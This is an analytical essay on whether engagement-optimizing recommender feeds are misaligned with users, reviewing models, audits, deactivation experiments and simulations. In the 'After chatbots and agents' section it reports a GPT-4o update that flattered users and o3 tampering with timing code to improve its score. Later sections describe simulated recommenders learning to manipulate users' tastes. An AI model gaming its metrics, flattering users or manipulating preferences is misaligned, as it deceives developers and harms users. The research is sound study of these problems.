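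In February 2020 Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician then at EPFL in Lausanne, argued that aligning existing systems such as YouTube's recommender should be a top priority even for people who worry mainly about AGI, because so much else depends on good information reaching people. Vendrov later wrote *What are you optimizing for?* with Jonathan Stray and others. Stray's papers dealt more with what platforms could measure and change than with superintelligence. CHAI's publications include several of his papers on recommenders and a 2022 paper on preference shifts by Carroll, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan. The 2022 paper gave researchers a way to model and test Russell's claim about recommenders changing users.

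### Misaligned with whom?

Many critics of feeds don't think anything went wrong with the objective. Franklin (2022), in slides for an AI safety workshop, wrote that the algorithms "are doing what they were designed to do", which is to make money for their owners by increasing the time people spend online. Unlike a paperclip machine, which would destroy its owner along with the rest of the world, Facebook's feed made its owner one of the richest companies in history. On this view, the company, or the business of selling attention, is misaligned.

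The objection holds in some cases but not others, depending on whether the company would have changed the objective if it had seen all the consequences. YouTube's 2012 switch away from views corrected a *specification error* of the kind Russell has in mind, because the old ranking was failing the company as well as its users. In early 2020, Facebook put its engagement metric ahead of a change that might have reduced false material, which looks more like a *conflict of interest*.

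Franklin describes a case in between. He thinks the changes recommenders cause in people's preferences are often unintended, but suit the owners by making users more predictable. Such an effect can persist without anyone at the company planning it, as long as it is profitable enough that nobody there has a reason to remove it.

Russell replies only in a footnote, citing the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who compared uncontrollable AI with corporations such as fossil-fuel companies, which maximize profit at the expense of humanity's future. If a company is itself an optimizer with the wrong objective, blaming it shifts Russell's argument from the algorithm to the company but does not refute it. The people who run the company may each have decent aims and still find it hard to give up revenue.

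But the reply changes the remedy. Russell's basic model has one person and one machine, and the machine has no interests of its own. A feed has an owner, users, advertisers and people who make posts, and it affects many people who never open it. A machine that learned its owner's preferences perfectly would resolve every specification error but not the conflicts of interest among these people. Addressing those conflicts would take laws, taxes or different ownership. Russell counts how a machine should weigh different people's interests among the unsolved problems.

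Vendrov and Nixon were more optimistic about the companies. They thought aligned recommenders did not exist yet because the research was difficult and no single firm could capture all the benefit. They expected technology companies to adopt such systems once someone had shown that they were practical and profitable, which made aligned recommenders "inevitable" on their model. That would make most of the problem technical, but if the 2020 decision was typical, Facebook would decline to use a better objective that researchers gave it.

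YouTube and Facebook had both presented their new objectives as better for users, and so invited people to judge their feeds by what users wanted. By that standard, a feed that left people worse off would be misaligned even if it made a lot of money.

### A question from Netflix

In a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender wrote that he did not know what it would mean for his system to be aligned. He was certain that people preferred Netflix's and YouTube's recommendations to a random selection, so in that sense he thought the systems were already aligned. Without a way to measure alignment, he could not tell whether a change had improved it.

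Another commenter was less certain even about the comparison with random videos. He had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they kept him on the site longer than he wanted. As a minimal test, he proposed that a recommender is aligned if the user is better off because it exists. This is a better test than comparing it with a random selection, but it is still easy to pass, because a feed could improve someone's life slightly when another ranking of the same posts would improve it much more.

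The Netflix engineer explained why asking people what they want is not enough. They say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality shows about crime. Few rate anything, and hardly anyone uses the settings that companies provide. If Netflix followed people's stated wishes and more of them cancelled, he asked, would that mean they had never really wanted the service?

He also pointed out that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, so it has a reason to maximize those rather than viewing time. In theory, this aligns the company with its customers as long as they pay only for what they want. An advertising business lacks this incentive because its users pay nothing and it earns more the longer they stay. But people also keep paying for things they wish they used less, so a renewed subscription is still only a proxy for what customers want.

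### After chatbots and agents

Russell called feeds "perhaps the clearest example" before chatbots and AI agents were in wide use. Those systems have since produced better-documented failures. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed training that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, a proxy much like Facebook's like button. That June the research group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes tampered with the code that measured programs' speed when asked to make them run faster.

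A system that tampers with a timer to improve its score is now the clearer example of a misspecified objective. The instructions, the score and the cheating are all on record, and the developer did not want the result, so the system was clearly misaligned with its developer. Recommender feeds are less clear on all these points, and the claim that they learned to manipulate people still needs evidence. But they remain the better example of a proxy that stayed in use for years, with billions of people, because it suited the company that chose it.

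## Whether engagement measures what users want

Russell's case against feeds starts from the difference between what people click on and what they want. The size of that difference depends partly on what it means to want something.

### Doing, saying and endorsing

Economists call what people choose their *revealed preference*, and engagement is a platform's record of it. A *stated preference* is what people say they want when asked. An *endorsed preference* is what they would stand by after thinking it over, knowing how things turned out.

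What people watch, how they rate it and whether they are glad afterward that they watched it often agree. For example, someone with a dripping tap watches a repair video to the end, gives it five stars, fixes the tap and is glad to have spent ten minutes on it.

Engagement can differ from what a user wants. Suppose a man opens a video app at eight in the evening to watch one video. He watches for three hours, rates every video four or five stars when the app asks, and goes to bed annoyed at having wasted the evening. Judged by his behaviour and ratings, the feed did very well. Because he rated the videos so highly, all three hours would count towards YouTube's "valued watchtime".

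A user who regrets staying up to watch three hours of videos may still have judged each one correctly, because a star rating records whether a video was good, not whether watching it was better than going to bed. The app could instead ask whether he is glad he stayed for three hours. His answer would still be a stated preference, but a more useful one, because it concerns the whole evening. Even then, he may decide by the weekend that he needed those three hours after a hard week. There is no moment at which a company can simply record what somebody endorses, so companies work with behaviour and survey answers.

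The gap between stated and revealed preferences is easier to measure. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a survey that recorded which posts young adults engaged with in a mock feed of eight. Participants also divided a fixed number of coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted to see. The researchers recorded a gap if someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content one coin or none. Such a person may have lacked self-control in the feed, or may have used the coins to present a flattering picture of their preferences. The same ambiguity applies to the Netflix engineer's remark that people ask for documentaries and then watch crime shows.

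Sincere requests can be a poor guide too. Stray and colleagues ask whether a recommender that can infer an eating disorder should withhold the dieting videos a user has asked for. Most people would probably see the case for doing so. But a company that overrides both what people do and what they say is claiming to know them better than they know themselves, and it should have strong evidence for that claim.

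### A user in two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of people like the three-hour viewer. They compare a feed to a party host who puts out a bowl of potato chips. When a guest empties the bowl, the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, but the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

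The model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1", which reacts only to the current item, and a "system 2", which thinks ahead. A session on a video app then runs as follows:

- While system 2 is interested, each video gives it an average value of $\bar v$ and costs it $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- After each video, system 2 wants to continue with probability $q$. Otherwise it has had enough and gets no more value, so it wants $1/(1-q)$ videos on average.
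- Each video also has a probability $p$ of appealing to system 1, which then starts the next one before system 2 can intervene. Kleinberg and his co-authors call $p$ the content's *moreishness*. It adds an average of $p/(1-p)$ videos after system 2 has had enough.

The expected value of a session to system 2, $S$, and its expected length, $T$, are therefore

$$E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

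If $E[S]$ would be negative, system 2 never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

The table applies these formulas to invented numbers. System 2 wants ten videos on average ($q=0.9$), and $W$ is 1. Enjoyment rises somewhat with moreishness ($\bar v=1.2+0.4p$).

| Moreishness $p$ | Value per video | Videos watched | Net value of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.40 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
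| 0.75 | 1.50 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 1.52 | 14.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.84 | 1.54 | 15.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.90 | 1.56 | 0 | 0 |

Raising engagement from 10 videos to 11 makes the user better off. Raising it further makes her worse off. At 15.3 videos she gets almost no value from the session, and the next change to the feed makes her quit. The platform sees only the number of videos watched (third column), so every change except the last looks like an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever value and moreishness rise together in this way, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user a net value of zero.

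The platform in this model has no conflict of interest with its users. It tries to make them happy but fails because it assumes their behaviour shows what they prefer. Replacing advertising with a business model that serves users better would therefore not fix this by itself, although a company that earns money from long sessions has less reason to look for the mistake.

In the model, the feed that maximizes engagement is close to the best one for the user if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Even without moreishness, engagement can be a poor proxy for what users want. For example, a long series of instructional videos can hold someone's interest for an hour when a short one would have answered the question.

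A platform could check whether engagement measures what users want by asking them after a session how worthwhile it was. If the answers improve with session length up to a point and then get worse, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming. The platform could also ask how long users had meant to stay.

In the model, users return whenever a session is worth more than nothing to them, so a user whose session is worth 0.1 comes back just like one whose session is worth 3. The usual objection, that people keep choosing these services, therefore shows only that sessions have some value to them. That is evidence against the stronger claim that feeds leave users worse off than no feed at all, but only if people correctly judge what the app does for them. This is an assumption of the model, and it may not hold for the three-hour viewer.

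A more philosophical objection is that Kleinberg and his co-authors treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos needs no justification would count some of the "unwanted" videos as a benefit.

### What an incomplete objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) find a similar pattern in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* without dividing the person into separate selves. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them.

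In their example, the designer of a feed wants to maximize the sum of four values: advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety, and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of these values can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure, so the designer tells the machine to maximize only those two.

Suppose, using invented starting values, that revenue and engagement each start at 1, variety and well-being each start at 7, and none can fall below zero. The total is 16. As the machine raises revenue and engagement to 5 each, variety and well-being fall to 5 each, and the total peaks at 20. If the machine keeps going until revenue and engagement reach 7 each, variety and well-being drop to 1 each and the total returns to 16. The machine stops only when revenue and engagement are about 7.07 each and variety and well-being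 are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, although the machine's own score rose at every step.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum. And if those minimums are low enough, the person's total utility falls below any level one cares to name. The second result requires quite a lot:

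- The person always wants more of every attribute, and limited resources force trade-offs between them.
- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one common reason for this.
- The machine pursues its objective to the limit.
- Nobody ever changes the objective.

Feeds clearly violate the last condition, since YouTube and Facebook both replaced their objectives. This matters because the paper shows that each round can improve things if the designer keeps updating the objective to cover whatever is most valuable at that point, and the machine changes the world slowly and without waste. Users can also leave. A feed that drove their well-being low enough would lose them, so the theorem's unlimited losses are not a realistic forecast for users. But closing an account would not stop a feed from damaging local politics or a teenager's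 friendships at school, and these harms could also reach people who never open the app.

The paper calls content recommendation perhaps the clearest demonstration of harm from misaligned objectives. Its theorems do not test that claim, because they show only what follows from the stated conditions and use no data from any feed.

### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with users' own opinions. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether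 they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Readers rated the tweets Twitter selected very slightly higher than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political tweets it selected lower than the newest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, and judged them much angrier, by 0.75.

Twitter's own randomized tests found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement ranking. When asked, though, users hardly preferred it to a newest-first feed. Engagement carries some information about what people want, but such a slight preference is a modest result for a sophisticated system, given that a newest-first feed doesn't select tweets for quality.

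Milli and colleagues provide some evidence that the answers were sincere, and that people weren't just reluctant to admit how much they enjoyed the political fights. They built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's timeline, and people trying to look high-minded would presumably have rejected those too.

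The third timeline also shows a risk of simply replacing engagement with survey answers. It showed people less from their opponents because that was part of what they had asked for. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility towards the other side, they greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more from their own side. However, the third timeline was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had picked.

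The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. The newest-first timeline also depended partly on the algorithm, because people tend to follow accounts that a feed has shown them. Because every question was about a single tweet, the study compares revealed with stated preferences but does not show what people would endorse about an evening on Twitter.

### Paying people to leave

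Economists have come closer to answering that question by paying people to stop using a service. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then randomly chose some of those who would accept less than $102 and paid them to stay off Facebook before the November 2018 midterm elections.

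People who were paid to leave Facebook gained about an hour a day, which they spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. They knew less about the news, but their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. Several weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook's mobile app about a fifth less than the control group.

People had asked for $100 to give up Facebook and then felt slightly better without it. On average they seem to have overestimated how much it benefited them, a mistake the model's forward-looking system 2 never makes. But they still wanted a substantial payment to stay off for another four weeks, so they had not concluded that it was worthless.

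A much larger experiment before the 2020 election found even smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who stayed off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with people who stayed off for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

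A payment of this kind measures what a service is worth to one person while everyone else stays on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how they valued leaving a platform for four weeks, either alone or with their fellow students. Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if the others stayed. They would have paid an average of $28 and $10, respectively, to have everyone leave, including themselves. Many used a platform they would have preferred not to exist, apparently because being the only one missing was worse than being there.

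This is the best answer so far to the argument that people keep choosing these services. Each student's choice made sense given what the others were doing, but it did not show that the platform made students better off. The sample included only students, whose social lives may depend on these apps more than other people's do, and it is hard to accurately imagine a whole campus leaving at once.

None of these experiments isolates the ranking objective. Deactivating Facebook removes event invitations, private groups and birthday reminders along with the feed. An Instagram that showed posts in chronological order could trap students just as well.

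*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, comes closest to measuring the impulsive part of use. Participants who were given a way to limit their future screen time used it and cut their social media use substantially. The paper estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on an economic model, but if it is roughly right, people would choose to spend most of the time they spend on these apps, although the rest still amounts to a very large number of hours.

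### Experiments that changed the feed

Some recent experiments changed the ranking while leaving people on the service. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for platforms. Engineers changed a short-video app's ranking to include predictions of how users would answer a satisfaction questionnaire, and tested it for seven days on about 5% of the main traffic. Reported satisfaction and watch time both rose, so the two goals evidently need not conflict, at least for small changes, much as in the upper rows of the table above. The engineers took the result as a sign of sustained value to users, but a week of data is too little to show that, and the three-hour viewer would have counted as a success on both measures.

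Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test without the platforms' involvement. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension rearranged the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people using desktop computers. It assigned 9,386 participants to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Some alternatives, for example, moved constructive posts higher in the feed, and another added news from reliable sources.

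Compared with the companies' own rankings, the alternatives taken together reduced active use by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but increased it by about 19 seconds on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and their well-being did not measurably change. The researchers had designed the alternatives mainly to reduce political hostility, which fell slightly, so the experiment did not test giving users what they want. The results still count against the assumption that a feed with less engagement bait would feel better to use.

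*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) more directly targets what people endorse. It uses language models to label the values that tweets express, then ranks a person's feed by the values that matter to that person. Its first experiment tested whether people could tell such a feed from their ordinary one. That is a necessary first step, but people can recognize their values in a feed without being better off.

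*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform's attempt to get people to go to sleep. Between one and five in the morning, the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. Among a randomly chosen group of users, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and it supplied more after their response to the campaign showed how much they liked it.

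The researchers describe this as a better match between users and content, which it was by revealed preference. But the platform had started the campaign because it thought people were up too late, and its software was now keeping them awake with different content. Viewing at three in the morning would increase if the feed had become more valuable, but also if it had only become harder to stop watching. As Kleinberg's model implies, one cannot tell which happened from records of viewing time.

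### Getting value out of behaviour

Behaviour is still the most plentiful evidence a platform has, so several researchers have tried to use it better. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) argue in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* that engagement is a crude proxy because it mostly records whether people chose something and shows little about how much it meant to them.

In one model, a service shows two items at a time, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are mildly valuable to everyone, while niche items are very valuable to a few people and have negative value for the rest. When shown two popular items, users pick one about 84% of the time, so a perfect recommendation can add at most 16 percentage points of engagement, but there is no such limit on the value it can add. If one user in a hundred values the niche items at 99 points each, finding those users adds about one point per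 user on average, compared with 1.86 points from popular items alone.

A service that maximizes engagement never looks for an item's fans when they are rare enough. Besbes and colleagues propose showing each user one item of each kind at first and watching what they pick. For a company that weights the future heavily, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' value by 53%. A company that cares only about the next choice loses 10.6% of engagement, which may explain why a short test would reject the idea. The gain is this large mostly because Besbes and colleagues assume that the rarer the fans, the more each of them values the item. But the method relies entirely on people's choices, so a service can learn a lot about value from engagement data if it first shows people enough variety.

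Subscriptions, as the Netflix engineer argued, give a company a better reason to look for that value. In the table above, the most a user would pay for a session is its net value, so a company funded by subscription fees would earn most at a moreishness of 0.5, which is also best for the user. A company paid by the minute would choose 0.84. In practice the difference is smaller, because cancellations are too rare and come too late to train a ranking on, and Stray and his co-authors note that recommenders struggle with such long-term outcomes. A streaming company may then use the same proxy as other companies, viewing time, to predict who will renew.

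The most developed proposal for combining signals is by Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, who tried it on Twitter with data from millions of users. They treat value as something nobody can observe directly, in the way psychologists treat intelligence, and infer it from behaviour. Instead of adding up points for likes and replies, the system ranks by

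$$P(V=1\mid \text{all recorded behaviours})$$

where $V$ is 1 if the user values the item and 0 otherwise.

Behaviour alone does not determine what $V$ means, so the designer chooses an *anchor*, a signal whose meaning seems clear. The Twitter study used the "See less often" button and assumed that people almost never value a tweet on which they press it. The anchor must carry information about value whatever else the user did, and must come after the other behaviours. Once a user has pressed the button, earlier clicks must not change what the press indicates about value. The model then estimates how strongly each behaviour indicates value, using the anchor and some rougher assumptions about how much more valuable Twitter's chosen tweets are than random ones.

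The model learned, without weights set by hand, that a retweet is better evidence of value than a reply, and a reply better than a click. It can also account for combinations of actions, whereas a weighted sum gives a reply the same points whatever else the user did. This would have helped with a formula like Facebook's, in which an angry comment could count for thirty likes.

Milli and her co-authors acknowledge that the designer still decides what value means when choosing the anchor. They also declined to judge their method by engagement, because that would have assumed that engagement measures value. But "See less often" is a complaint about one tweet. Someone who likes every tweet but regrets spending three hours of his evening on them never presses it, and the model would treat those hours as evidence that he valued nearly everything he saw.

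## Whether recommenders change users to make them more predictable

Using a feed for years may change what a person wants, and no measure of engagement or satisfaction would record that change. Russell's most alarming premise is that feeds learn to change users' tastes because doing so makes users more predictable and leads them to click more.

### Four claims in one

The idea that recommenders change users to make them more predictable combines four claims that need different evidence. Suppose YouTube suggests a chess video to a man who has never watched one, and a year later he watches chess every evening.

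- **Influence:** the suggestion changed what he does.
- **Preference shift:** it changed what he wants. This doesn't follow from influence, because he may always have been someone who would enjoy chess and only needed to learn that the videos existed.
- **Predictability:** he has become easier to predict. A new hobby could also have the opposite effect, by adding to the things he might click on.
- **Reward-seeking:** the system suggested the first chess video because a man who likes chess would earn it more clicks later.

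Reward-seeking is the hardest of these to establish, because a prediction that he might click on the video that evening is usually a simpler explanation. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose an exact test that compares the rule the system has learned for choosing items with the rule the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. If the two rules ever choose differently, the system is exploiting its influence, which they call *user tampering*.

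For example, if people click on extreme political videos straight away, a feed would show those videos in either world. Its users might still become more extreme, but their later clicks would not be the reason the feed showed them the videos.

### Looking one click ahead, or a thousand

A myopic system chooses each item for its immediate expected reward. A long-horizon system learns to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards from the standard model, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t\gamma^{t}r_t]$, where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma=0$, the system is myopic.

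In an invented example, a feed shows a user two videos in a row. At first, she has a 10% chance of clicking on a cooking video and a 6% chance of clicking on a political one. If the first video is political, she develops a taste for politics, and her chance of clicking on a second political video rises to 18%. A cooking video doesn't change her tastes.

| First video | Clicks on first | Best rate on second | Total if $\gamma=0$ | Total if $\gamma=0.9$ |
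|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.190 |
| Politics | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.222 |

The myopic system shows cooking. The long-horizon system gives up four percentage points now to gain eight later, which is worthwhile whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

Suppose, more realistically, that a single video has a one in a thousand chance of permanently changing someone's tastes. Showing politics first still loses 0.04 clicks, but it now adds an average of only 0.00008 clicks to each later showing. With $\gamma=0.9$, all later showings together count as much as nine immediate ones, so the total gain is about 0.0007 clicks and the system shows cooking. With $\gamma=0.999$, they count as much as 999 immediate ones, so the gain is about 0.08 clicks and the system shows politics. Tiny effects on people are therefore worth pursuing only if the system plans hundreds of showings ahead.

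The system would also have to discover the effect. An ordinary randomized test would need roughly 220 million showings in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.00008 in click rates. The largest platforms have that many, but a learning algorithm would have to separate this effect from every other reason people click, across millions of videos.

### Selection without planning

A myopic system gains nothing by changing its users, but the process that produces the system may still select versions that change them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *hidden* if a behaviour would improve a system's results but training does not lead the system to adopt it. They showed that changing the training method can reveal such an incentive, even if the goal stays the same.

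In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses it half a point immediately and earns it a full point in the next round. A program trained with $\gamma=0$ should always defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then trained many copies at once and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that happened to cooperate were collecting points from their previous round, so they scored well and were copied. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although each program's own training still ignored future rewards.

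Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicted which article a user would click on. Seeing a topic made users more interested in it, and users who saw what they liked came back more often. Selecting among 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At equal levels of accuracy, selection caused more change only among recommenders that were right over 60% of the time. The simulation shows that selection can amplify changes in taste, but not that real feeds cause them, because the researchers built those changes into the simulation.

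Platforms run a similar selection process when they test new versions of a feed on live users and keep whichever scores best. A user normally stays in the same group throughout a test, so a version that makes people easier to please gets credit for their later clicks. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving their programs between environments, so that none of them benefited from its own earlier effects. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. A platform could do the equivalent by moving users between versions every day, but that would make it much harder to measure anything that builds up slowly.

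The comparison with live tests has limits, though. A platform judges each proposed change over days or weeks and can only test so many. Such tests may be enough to favour a formula that makes people check the app out of habit, but they are a very crude way to find a series of videos that would change a particular person's politics.

Platforms also regularly retrain their models on behaviour that the feed has already influenced. If a user clicks on political posts because her feed has been full of them, the next model will predict more such clicks and show her more politics. This loop could narrow her feed and make her more predictable, even if the system gets no reward for the narrowing. The claim that recommenders make users more predictable could therefore be true even if they don't do it to gain reward.

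### What Facebook and YouTube deployed

Most recommenders used in practice in the 2010s estimated immediate engagement and ignored how recommendations affect later behaviour, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), by researchers from Google, YouTube and the University of Texas. But Facebook and YouTube had started using reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a system to optimize for long-term outcomes.

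*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook used reinforcement learning for notifications. The older system predicted whether a person would click on a notification and whether it would lead to meaningful interactions, then combined the predictions in a weighted sum. This missed benefits that appeared long after Facebook sent the notification. The new system estimated the total future reward from sending a notification, $Q(\text{send})$, and from dropping it, $Q(\text{drop})$, and sent it if $Q(\text{send})$ was sufficiently larger. The system was rewarded for activity on Facebook and penalized for each notification it sent.

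Facebook retrained this system every day on data from people who had received its notifications. In a live test, it at first performed as well as the old system, then better. For people who manage Facebook pages, the training data covered several weeks so that the system could identify which of them notifications would help keep active in the long run. Gauci and colleagues do not give the discount factor, so it is unclear how far ahead either version effectively planned.

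Facebook's engineers had a tool to check whether a problem suited reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has no advantage over ordinary prediction if nothing the system knows about its current situation helps predict the next one. The success of the notification system suggests that sending a notification did affect people's later behaviour in ways the software could use. This is fairly good evidence that Facebook rewarded software for influencing people. But the system could only send or drop a notification, so it might have made people open the app more often, but it could not choose posts that would change their opinions.

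YouTube came closer to what Russell describes. In a 2019 paper, Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described a system that used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to pick candidates from millions of videos. They added up rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours and reported that viewing time rose in live tests. The New York Times reported that year that Chen had called the system YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. YouTube told the newspaper that it aimed to make recommendations more accurate by countering a bias towards popular videos.

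Chen's remark is the best public evidence that a platform wanted a recommender to change its users. But a "different state" might only mean an interest in another kind of video, and a horizon of 4 to 10 hours is about an evening's viewing. A system with that horizon can learn that one video leads to a long session, but it is not rewarded for making someone easier to predict next month.

Long horizons are also hard to train. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a more recent recommender that learns to maximize reward over a whole session. It cannot experiment on users during training, so it learns from records of what an earlier system showed them. To correct for the difference between the two systems, it weights a recorded sequence of choices by

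$$\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid x_t)}$$

where each fraction compares how likely the new and old systems are to choose item $a_t$ in situation $x_t$. If the new system is twice as likely to make each of ten choices, that sequence gets a weight of 1,024. A few unusual records can then dominate the result, and the problem gets worse as sequences get longer. And if the old system never tried some sequence of recommendations, the records contain no evidence of what it would do to a user.

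### Simulated users

Researchers cannot observe real users' preferences directly, and training a system to manipulate those users would be unethical, so the main demonstrations of reward-seeking use simulated users.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle. The users started with similar tastes and gradually adopted more "convenient" ones, which the content they expected to see would satisfy. Users chose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from anyone whose tastes moved there.

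The researchers trained a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one on these users. They then asked how much each user would have valued the items they chose if they still had their original tastes, and if they had the tastes they would have developed from being shown items at random.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under starting tastes | Value under tastes formed by random items |
|---|---|---|---|
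| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but what users chose had slightly negative value by their original standards. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. The researchers trained the penalized version by adding both measures of value to the training goal. This reduced engagement somewhat but kept users much closer to their original tastes.

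Carroll and colleagues did not present the two comparison standards as ideal. A system designed only to preserve someone's starting tastes would interfere with ordinary learning and growing up. They also acknowledged that they had chosen a setup in which the long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, omitted this caveat from its summary, which said the study "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", although those systems had been tested only on simulated users.

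Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simpler political simulation. A recommender shows a user 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. A "strong left" user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each post from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

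The system learned a strategy with three phases. It spent roughly the first quarter of the posts identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mainly showed posts from the opposing side, which got few clicks but hardened the user's views. For the rest of the session it showed posts from the user's own side, which got extra clicks because of the hardened views. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, including partisan users it had not been trained on. It showed centrist posts to the centrist user, whose tastes it could not change.

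This is a clear case of reward-seeking, because the middle phase only makes sense if changing the user increases the system's reward. But a crude alternative that chose sources at random for ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this worrying, because their system consistently settled on manipulation even though it added little reward. The small difference also suggests that a fairly small penalty might have been enough to prevent the manipulation.

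The strategy depends on the assumption that opposing posts harden people's views. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption partly on a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who paid Twitter users to follow an account that shared views from the other side. Republicans became more conservative, but Democrats showed no clear change. In a later experiment by Ro'ee Levy, Facebook users who received news from outlets on the other side became slightly less hostile to the opposing party. If real people respond differently from the simulated ones, a system trained on real people would need a different strategy, and might not find one that works.

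### Doubts about the mechanism

The effective altruist who asked on a forum for evidence of Russell's claim doubted that changing people would benefit feeds much. The thousand-to-one example supports this doubt over short horizons. Over long horizons, whether the doubt holds depends on how large and lasting the effects are. Someone replied that Facebook's notification system seemed to plan at least a little, and took this as a reason for more concern. Another reply compared feeds to partisan television channels, which many people believe have changed their relatives. If they have, a recommender could change people just by steering them to such channels. That would show influence and perhaps a preference shift, but not that the software steered people there to get later clicks.

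Rohin Shah raised a different doubt in the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay. One of the two had argued that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, a small but growing share, could carry out complex new sequences of actions to pursue an objective. Shah asked how he knew this, and wrote that most systems trained this way are better described as repeating what worked in the past. He allowed for possible exceptions such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go.

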